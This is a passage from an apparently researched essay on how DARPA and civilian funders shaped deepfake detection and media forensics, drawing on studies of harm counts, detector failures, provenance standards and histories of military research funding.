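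The programs fall between these two cases. Almost all of them included general detectors, but they differed in the work around the detector, which matched the intended user's needs quite closely. DARPA paid for ranking and attribution because analysts have too much material and need to know who is behind it. Christodorescu and colleagues add that attribution also matters legally, because the US government's authority to respond can depend on who made the fake. The EU paid for searchable debunks because reporters keep meeting the same false claims.

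Some of the same people worked for both kinds of funder, which weakens the agreement on detectors as evidence. The Naples laboratory that took part in both DARPA programs was also a partner in vera.ai. DARPA's categories have also spread. Syracuse University sorts the student- and faculty-built tools in its Newhouse Synthetic Media Lab into detection, attribution and characterization, which were SemaFor's three tasks.

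### Counting the harms

Each organization that counts harmful fakes counts only the kind it was set up to deal with, so the totals for different harms come from very different methods.

The most alarming figures are for sexual imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts find and confirm child sexual abuse material online, counted 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Analysts examined the videos, so there is little doubt that they exist, but the total depends on where the analysts looked and what the public reported. In February 2026 UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, used surveys to estimate that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. Surveys can reach victims who never told the police, but they miss children who don't know about the fake or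 won't discuss it.

*Fit for Purpose* uses a database of political deception that is careful but small, because the researchers included only items that others had already verified. In that database, 30.6 percent of the deepfake videos are from 2024, compared with 18.5 percent from 2018 to 2020 combined. The researchers attribute the increase to easier-to-use tools. The database focuses on prominent American politicians, so it is a poor guide to elections elsewhere.

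Fraud is harder to count. Banks record how much a customer lost, but often nobody learns whether the voice on the phone was synthetic. Wartime fakes mostly come to light one at a time, like the videos of a strike on the USS Abraham Lincoln. WITNESS, a human rights organization that helps people use video as evidence, reports that 30 percent of its suspected deepfakes come from partners in Africa, 28 percent each from Asia and Europe, and 14 percent from Latin America. Those shares partly reflect where WITNESS has partners, but they help balance a database made up mostly of American politicians.

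These counts can't be ranked against one another, and they don't measure damage. One convincing video of a missile launch might do more harm than thousands of fakes that nobody believed, and a defense agency has good reason to prepare for rare disasters. Still, sexual imagery is the harm with the strongest evidence of scale, and it was missing from SemaFor's plan. It is also missing from the stated aims of the NSF and EU projects described above, although Lyu's work on disrupting generators might help victims. Only the British plans mention it. Its absence from SemaFor's plan is therefore poor evidence of a specifically military skew, since civilian funders mostly neglected it too.

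### What journalists need from a detector

WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious media from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic experts. For *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak of WITNESS studied the force's cases from March 2023 to April 2025 and interviewed the experts and fact-checkers. *TRIED* describes failures that rarely show up in laboratory scores.

Experts could not assess a video that supposedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine because its picture quality was too poor. Detectors failed on a walkie-talkie recording from the war in Sudan because radio speech sounds unlike the audio in their training data. In another Sudanese case, the tool could not process the local language. Dark skin and heavy compression together hindered analysis of a video of a Ghanaian politician. A method that compares suspicious media with known recordings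 could not help a local journalist in Venezuela because too little footage of the journalist existed. The DARPA-funded models of one person's movements have the same limitation.

Treating real videos as fake matters as much as missing fakes. Online detectors wrongly flagged an authentic video of a former chief minister of Yangon, in Myanmar. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a real video of his own speech as a deepfake. The experts concluded that the video was authentic but struggled to give evidence of this, because showing that nobody altered a video is much harder than pointing to an alteration.

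anlen and Wojciak trace much of this to training data, which often consists of English and Spanish material or "talking head" videos like those in FaceForensics++. They suggest considering how a tool's funding affects the data its makers use. They offer no test of that idea, though DARPA did help pay for the original *FaceForensics* and ran SemaFor in English. The cases also can't show how often detectors fail in general, because people send WITNESS the items they could not settle themselves. In *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (2025), anlen argues that the relief when AI did not swing the elections of 2024 drew attention away from exactly these people.

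The reply is that a face-swap is technically the same whether it shows a senator, a schoolgirl or a company director, so a good detector of synthetic faces serves all of them. There is some evidence for this in the use of laboratory forensic methods against fraud. Hany Farid's team at Berkeley, with early funding from a University of California program, deployed its detection tools on LinkedIn against fraudulent accounts, according to the UC Noyce Initiative's *UCNI 2023-24 Annual Impact Report*.

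But *Fit for Purpose* also tested Incode, a commercial detector built to verify identities from faces. It rejected pictures in which it found no face or only a small one. On the political images it accepted, its AUC was 52.7 percent, close to guessing, and on videos it was 44.7 percent. Gazis and colleagues blame many failures in practice on treating deepfake detection as one uniform problem. A tool that checks selfies for a bank is given a large, front-facing face, while a political fake may show a crowd or a burning flag, or be a cartoonish meme.

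Retraining narrows this gap. According to anlen and Wojciak, open-source detectors improved significantly on Deepfake-Eval-2024 after researchers tuned them on varied real-world fakes. A general detector can probably serve many users if somebody pays to collect examples from each of them and keeps paying for new ones as generators change. DARPA's programs did little of this for people other than the agency's intended users.

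In July 2025, Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS released a test set for AI forensics. In *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics*, Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2025) criticize older benchmarks for holding many examples from few generators. Theirs has 250 images from each of 43 image generators and speech from 40 voice-cloning methods, with extra versions that add noise or stretch the recording. They kept the number per generator small partly to discourage people from training on it. They also included cases from WITNESS that experts had labeled likely manipulated, likely authentic or inconclusive. The inconclusive label is sensible because newsrooms often need to know that a file is too degraded to judge.

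### Provenance and the C2PA standard

Industry led the work on provenance. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021. Truepic had earlier bought Izitru, the forensic tool that DARPA wanted for MediFor.

The coalition's standard, shown to the public as "Content Credentials", attaches a signed record called a manifest to a file. When a participating camera saves a picture, it writes a manifest that can state the time, the device and other details. It also computes a hash, a short code derived from the picture's data, and signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone can check the signature against the signer's certificate and compute the hash again. If someone has altered the picture without recording the change, the hashes will not match. Editing software that supports the standard adds a new manifest that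 refers back to the old one, so a viewer can trace the recorded edits.

The signature shows who vouched for the file, but it doesn't prove that the scene was real. Someone could get a valid record by photographing a fake on a good screen. Anyone can also remove the record, as platforms often do with metadata, and a file without one could be a forgery or a genuine video from an old phone. *Fit for Purpose* warns that platforms relying on such labels could falsely reassure people that unmarked content is trustworthy. anlen and Wojciak think provenance standards can't be used universally because of problems with implementation, trust and unequal access to technology. A witness filming soldiers may also have good reason not to attach a signed history to the footage.

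The standard is most useful to a military for its own pictures. In January 2025 the US National Security Agency and its counterparts in Australia, Canada and Britain published guidance encouraging organizations to adopt Content Credentials. The guidance does not require any armed service to sign its photographs. A 2023 executive order had directed federal agencies towards tools for authenticating official content, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

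DARPA knew about this approach. Christodorescu and colleagues describe MediFor's chart of forgers' skills and resources, and say such analysis could show where defenses like provenance and watermarking were most needed. The agency still put its money into detection, probably because its analysts could not expect enemies to sign their files. Camera makers and software companies could build a standard without defense money and had commercial reasons to do so. Provenance also becomes useful only when many companies adopt it and keep supporting it, which is hard for a research agency that funds programs for four years to arrange.

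## What studies of military research funding have found

DARPA and civilian funders are difficult to compare because the same researchers, datasets and ideas appear in work funded by both. Historians, sociologists and economists have faced similar problems in fields that received defense money earlier and often in larger amounts. Their studies of physics, oceanography, semiconductors, language processing and Air Force contracting give some idea of which effects to expect in media forensics.

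### Physics without a baseline

The longest dispute concerns American physics after the Second World War. In a 1987 article on quantum electronics, the historian Paul Forman argued that military money had turned physicists toward subjects that served national security. According to Forman's figures, cited in Kaiser's *Cold War Classroom* (2020), the military supplied 96 percent of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954. The historian Stuart Leslie took a similar view of MIT and Stanford. According to *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017), Leslie thought security priorities had all but guaranteed a distorted course of research that a more traditional university would not have chosen.

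Daniel Kevles replied to Forman in the same journal three years later with *Cold war and hot physics*. He agreed that defense-related agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science between 1945 and 1957. But physics flourished under them, including high-energy particle physics, which had much less direct use for national security than microelectronics did. In his account, the money made physics more diverse and also tied it into the national security system.

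Both can be right about the facts, because they differ over the baseline. Calling physics distorted requires some idea of how it would otherwise have developed, and when nearly all the money is military, there is no other physics from the same country and period to compare it with. The most likely alternative may have been far fewer physicists, rather than the same physicists doing purer work. Scholars were still trading barbs over Forman's word "distorting" nearly a quarter-century after the Soviet Union collapsed, according to an essay in Berfrois.

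Some cases fit both views. Physics Today describes research by the historian Benjamin Wilson, who found that the prospect of shooting down missiles with lasers gave rise to nonlinear optics, a field of physics, in the early 1960s. It is hard to say what that field displaced.

The baseline problem applies to media forensics in nearly the same way, but the scale of military funding is smaller. DARPA supported about 7 percent of the deepfake publications counted in 2021, and researchers who disliked the research problems it set could apply to NSF or the European Union. American image forensics between 2016 and 2020 may have depended on one sponsor more than that worldwide count suggests, but still much less than physics did in 1954.

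### What the Navy left unstudied

The history of oceanography is more useful for thinking about neglected subjects. In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed using Alvin, a US Navy-funded submersible, to study giant squid. The Navy was the main funder of American marine research, but it needed to know about the seafloor and the water its submarines moved through, and sea life was not a priority. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* uses the squid to introduce the historian Naomi Oreskes's argument. In *Science on a Mission*, Oreskes (2020) credits Navy money with great advances, especially on plate tectonics and deep ocean circulation, and also asks what it left unknown.

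*Science on a Mission*, the philosophers of science Watkins and Ohnesorge's review of the book, sorts its cases by kind of influence. Several of these cases seem to have a counterpart in forensics.

The Navy's need for sonar led to new knowledge about the ocean. Sound bends at the thermocline, the layer where ocean temperature changes quickly with depth, so the Navy funded research on this feature, which almost everyone else had ignored. One result was an influential model of how deep water circulates. Research in DARPA's SemaFor program on contradictions between pictures and their captions could have added knowledge in the same way if more of it had become public.

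The Navy also restricted data. Oceanographers could not discuss classified measurements with colleagues who had no clearance, which held back the acceptance of plate tectonics. Some deliberately blurred the seafloor maps they published. Restrictions on media forensics research were milder. Universities could publish their methods, and outsiders mainly lacked access to Lockheed Martin's integrated system and perhaps SemaFor's test collections.

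The submersible Alvin shows how a sponsor's priorities can influence other people's work through equipment. The Navy wanted it for underwater warfare and rescue, and scientists later used it for basic research. The closest equivalent in forensics is a shared dataset, which a laboratory with no defense contract may use for years because it is available.

Oreskes found the neglect of marine biology striking because it discouraged research on how the Navy's own technology affected underwater life. Much later, public and political pressure forced oceanographers who wanted to measure ocean warming with sound to study the possible harm to marine mammals first. The equivalent in forensics would be research on the harm that detectors do, for example when one labels an authentic recording as fake. SemaFor did pay for a study of political bias in language models used to detect misinformation, so it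 did not neglect this question entirely. Fake sexual images look like a closer match to the giant squid, but civilian funders mostly neglected them too, which Oreskes's explanation would not predict.

Some oceanographers who worked on Navy grants reject this history. They recall that the Office of Naval Research looked for able people and let them choose their own problems, and they point out that every funder has to turn proposals down. The office's spending gives them some support, since half of its research and development money went to nonmilitary work, mostly at universities, according to Physics Today. But letting physical oceanographers choose their own problems within their field would not have helped Aldrich.

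Participants' own memories are difficult evidence of how military funding affected research. Oreskes argues that oceanographers more often claimed afterwards that military interests had not influenced their projects than invented military relevance to get Navy money. This differs from the common story that they "painted their projects blue" to win funding. They may have denied the influence because they had faith in basic science, wanted to seem trustworthy, and shared the Navy's anti-communism, which made its priorities feel natural. If Oreskes is right, asking forensic researchers whether DARPA changed their plans would settle little. A laboratory might exaggerate its military relevance in a proposal and play it down in an interview, and neither statement would show what it would have done without the contract.

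### How DARPA's managers steer a field

In *Rethinking the role of the state in technology development* (2010), Erica Fuchs followed DARPA's Microsystems Technology Office from 1992 to 2008 through its work on four semiconductor materials technologies. She relied on more than fifty interviews, mostly to learn what program managers did.

Before 2001, a DARPA manager typically began by gathering leading scientists, most of them academics, to discuss new directions. The manager looked for ideas that several of them shared without knowing it and gave each of those scientists a little money. They then had to attend workshops and share early results. Companies and other funding agencies also took DARPA's support as a sign that the direction was sound, so more money often followed. After 2001, under the director Tony Tether, managers used similar methods but now aimed to have the industry develop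 a technology in line with long-term commercial and military goals. They brought established suppliers together with academics and start-ups, and ran invitation-only workshops where competing firms shared knowledge.

Fuchs shows that DARPA had already swung between looser and tighter control of research several times before Tether, whom many computer scientists accused of destroying the old agency. Jack Ruina, the director from 1961, valued scientific merit above immediate military relevance. In 1970 Congress barred the military from funding research without a direct or apparent relationship to a military function. The rule did not last long, but it shortened the time horizons of government research. From 1975 George Heilmeier required every proposal to answer six questions, including how to measure success and what the "mid-term exams" would be. How tightly DARPA steered research has therefore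 depended a good deal on the director and the decade.

Fuchs's study probably applies to media forensics better than the others do, because it describes the same agency, DARPA, doing the same job. Turek said openly that DARPA sometimes pays to start a research community, and SemaFor's compulsory "hackathons" resemble the workshops Fuchs described.

Two things make it harder to tell whether military funding has skewed the research. When a DARPA manager picks up ideas already circulating among researchers, the funding amplifies part of the field, so some of what looks like the Pentagon's agenda began as the researchers' own. And if DARPA's backing encouraged other funders to pay for deepfake detection, the civilian programs that came later are not an independent comparison. In forensics, nobody has documented that influence on other funders.

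Fuchs chose technologies that became important to computing and telecommunications, so the study explains how managers steer research successfully but not how often their steering fails. Large industries were also ready to use those technologies, whereas the market for detectors was small when MediFor began.

### Benchmarks in language research

DARPA can also steer a field by deciding how to measure progress. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, for about an hour each. They grouped the answers by theme and checked the trends people described against the field's publication archive.

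Senior researchers remembered a small community funded by "patient money" from DARPA, with no required deliverables. Researchers showed each other small demonstrations and judged them by whether a machine had ever done such a thing before. Measuring every system on a common dataset became common in the late 1990s and early 2000s. One participant attributed much of this change to Tether, whose attitude they summed up as "show me the metrics" every year.

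The participants disagreed sharply about whether benchmarks helped. Some said that ideas that did not score well at once lost their funding, which they partly blamed for the long neglect of neural networks until about 2011. Others said that common tests brought people together and got rid of methods whose main attraction was elegance. Nearly all thought benchmarks were no longer sufficient, though many still considered them necessary.

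DARPA was only one possible cause of the emphasis on metrics. The field was growing fast, from 715 publishing authors in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, and people could no longer judge work through personal acquaintance. Methods from statistics and machine learning were arriving at the same time and brought a habit of measurement. Other participants named two DARPA program managers as key players alongside Tether, and Heilmeier's "mid-term exams" were older still. The participants had stayed in the field and succeeded, almost all at Western institutions, so the study probably misses people whose ideas lost out to the metrics.

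Media forensics research can't be compared before and after the introduction of common tests, because such tests were already normal in computing when MediFor started. The complaint about slow-starting ideas may still apply. SemaFor set numerical targets from its first phase, so a team with an untried method for finding contradictions would have been safer adding a familiar statistical detector. That would help explain why so many of the tools in SemaFor's public catalog are statistical, although the teams' reasons are not on record.

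Participants also described popular software as a kind of implicit funding. A free, well-supported tool makes some projects easier, and all others harder by comparison. Forensic datasets have the same effect. A student with no grant can train a face-swap detector on FaceForensics++ in an afternoon, but a student interested in cloned voices in Sudanese Arabic would have to collect the recordings first.

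### What the Pentagon's calls have in common

For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), Widder, Gururaja and Suchman started with 46,175 solicitations from the US government's grants website, narrowed these to 9,292 from the Defense Department, and kept the 7,187 that were PDF files, which date from late 2007 to late 2023. To navigate these, they built a searchable database, grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters (usually the year), and used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics. They then read selected documents closely, including three long-running series of basic research calls and a set of DARPA calls that mention AI.

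Researchers have found a recurring formula in military funding calls, which they call "one small problem". The military praises a technique's success, then says that it needs more research because the technique does not yet work under realistic conditions. In a 2021 call, for instance, it noted the dramatic success of reinforcement learning at chess and Go but doubted that the technique would apply to "problems of practical interest". The formula justifies both past and future spending.

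DARPA's case for SemaFor closely follows this formula of praising a method and then listing its shortcomings, since DARPA had recently funded one of the methods it wanted the field to move beyond. But statistical detectors really were weak, and a call can follow the formula whether or not the problem it describes is genuine. Widder and colleagues also did not compare these calls with civilian ones, and an NSF call could easily follow the same formula.

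They argue more broadly that researchers and the military enlist each other. Researchers learn to describe their work in military terms, and the military adopts techniques that excite researchers. Deep learning and GANs appeared in the calls shortly after they became prominent in academic work. The influence was gradual and partial, however. Calls from 2017 and 2018 criticized deep learning's "crippling fragility", and several barred proposals that used it. Those restrictions make it more believable that SemaFor refused some proposals based on sensor noise, as ExecutiveBiz reported. MediFor also fits the argument, since DARPA added GANs to its plans after researchers had made them convincing.

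Widder and colleagues also object to the label "basic research", which they think lets academics avoid considering what the military will do with their work. Such labels look even more flexible in the case of MediFor, because the same work could count as applied research in DARPA's budget and fundamental research under the publication rules.

Solicitations describe what funders hope to get from research, and Widder and colleagues did not examine which proposals won or what the winners did. They call their results indicative, not comprehensive. Two of the three, Widder and Gururaja, also worked on the interview study of language researchers, so the two studies are not fully independent. They write as critics of American militarism, though Gururaja acknowledges some military funding for other work.

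### Open and narrow topics at the Air Force

The strongest evidence on cause and effect comes from research on small companies. In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) studied an Air Force program that pays small firms for research and development. Its conventional topics are very specific, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 the Air Force also ran open topics, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the service might need.

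Firms that win awards are usually better than firms that lose, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. Howell and colleagues instead used a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above and just below a cutoff. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the Air Force funded the highest totals until the money ran out. If it had money for ten awards, the firms ranked tenth and eleventh would be nearly identical, and which of them won would be close to luck. If firms just above the cutoff do better afterwards than firms just below it, across many competitions, the award probably caused the difference. No evaluator could easily arrange the result, and 81 percent of applicants had at least one sub-score that didn't match the outcome, such as a loser who had beaten a winner on one criterion.

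The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award. The effects below are percentage-point changes in the probability of each outcome.

| Outcome by January 2023 | Winning an open award | Winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Defense contract outside the small-business program | +11.4 | No significant effect |
| Venture capital investment | +12 | No effect |
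| Any new patent | +8.9 | Negative, weakly significant |
| Highly original patent | +7 | No effect |
| Further small-business awards | No effect | Positive, weakly significant |

Open awards had a large estimated effect on defense contracts, about 69 percent of the sample average, though the margin of error was wide. They achieved this with less money, about $50,000 for three months, compared with $150,000 for nine months for conventional awards. Conventional awards seem mainly to have helped firms win more of the same awards, which Howell and colleagues call lock-in.

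Howell and colleagues tested whether the results for open topics arose because those topics attracted better or younger companies. The results held when they controlled for firms' age, size and technology. Among 507 firms that had applied for conventional topics before trying an open one, winning the open one raised the chance of a defense contract by 15.1 percentage points. The researchers also used software to measure how much the proposals for each conventional topic varied, as a sign of how loosely the Air Force had written it. Winning a loosely written topic led to more and better patents than winning a tightly written one. The effect on venture capital was the exception, since it seems to depend more on which firms apply.

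Jason Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Sabrina Howell was an unpaid government employee for the study, so the team was close to the reform it assessed. However, the scores and cutoffs left them little room to favor it. The study, *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025), has since appeared in a leading economics journal.

The sponsor, the evaluation process and the military users were the same in both halves of the comparison. By design, only the way the Air Force wrote the call and the size and length of the award differed. How a solicitation is written can therefore change what happens to the research, even when the funder stays the same. So in media forensics, a comparison of DARPA with NSF mixes two differences, because NSF is civilian and its calls are often looser.

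SemaFor fell between the Air Force's two kinds of topic. It fixed the tasks, the material and the numerical targets but left most of the choice of method to bidders. DARPA's broad calls since 2024 are closer to the Air Force's open topics. Judging by the Air Force evidence, these calls should help results reach users, which was a weakness of SemaFor. They would not necessarily help the subjects that SemaFor left out, because firms applying under the open topics still had to interest the Air Force.

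The exact figures from these studies do not apply to media forensics. A $50,000 award to a start-up has little in common with an $11 million contract for a research institute, and patents and venture capital are poor measures of whether a detector works.

### Distortion or addition

All of these scholars, whatever their method, found that defense money changed research agendas. They disagree about whether anything was lost, and historians since Forman have mostly been more cautious on this question. The essays that Heyck and Kaiser (2010) introduce in *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War* show that the source and scale of the money did not determine the results. Military-funded interviews with Soviet refugees led researchers to conclude that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. Game theory, developed to study war, became a tool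 for peace studies and evolutionary biology. Purdue's MediFor-funded work on faked figures in scientific papers is a modest example of the same thing.

These cases show that a funder doesn't control what researchers find, but the funder may still have influenced which questions they studied, and Oreskes's argument is mainly about that influence. For example, a scientist can reach a conclusion about the Soviet Union that the military dislikes and still be studying the Soviet Union because the military asked.

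Whether funding adds to a field or distorts it depends largely on where the researchers come from. A grant that brings in someone who would otherwise have left research takes little away from other work, but one that moves an expert from one forensic problem to another takes time away from the first. The Air Force study found some evidence of distortion, since firms that won tightly written topics went on to patent less than similar firms that narrowly lost. Winners of open topics patented more, which is closer to adding to the field.

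Military funding probably both redirected existing media forensics researchers and brought in new ones. Specialists such as Fridrich and Memon were working in the field before MediFor, and contracts may have changed which problems people like them chose. The programs also drew in speech and language researchers and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, who might otherwise never have worked on fakes.

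Repeating the Air Force study for DARPA would be very hard, because the design needs a ranking and a cutoff, and a DARPA manager can pass over a highly rated proposal for one that suits the program better. A weaker version could compare what funded laboratories published before and after their awards with the output of laboratories that bid and lost. That would require the names of the unsuccessful bidders, which DARPA has not published.
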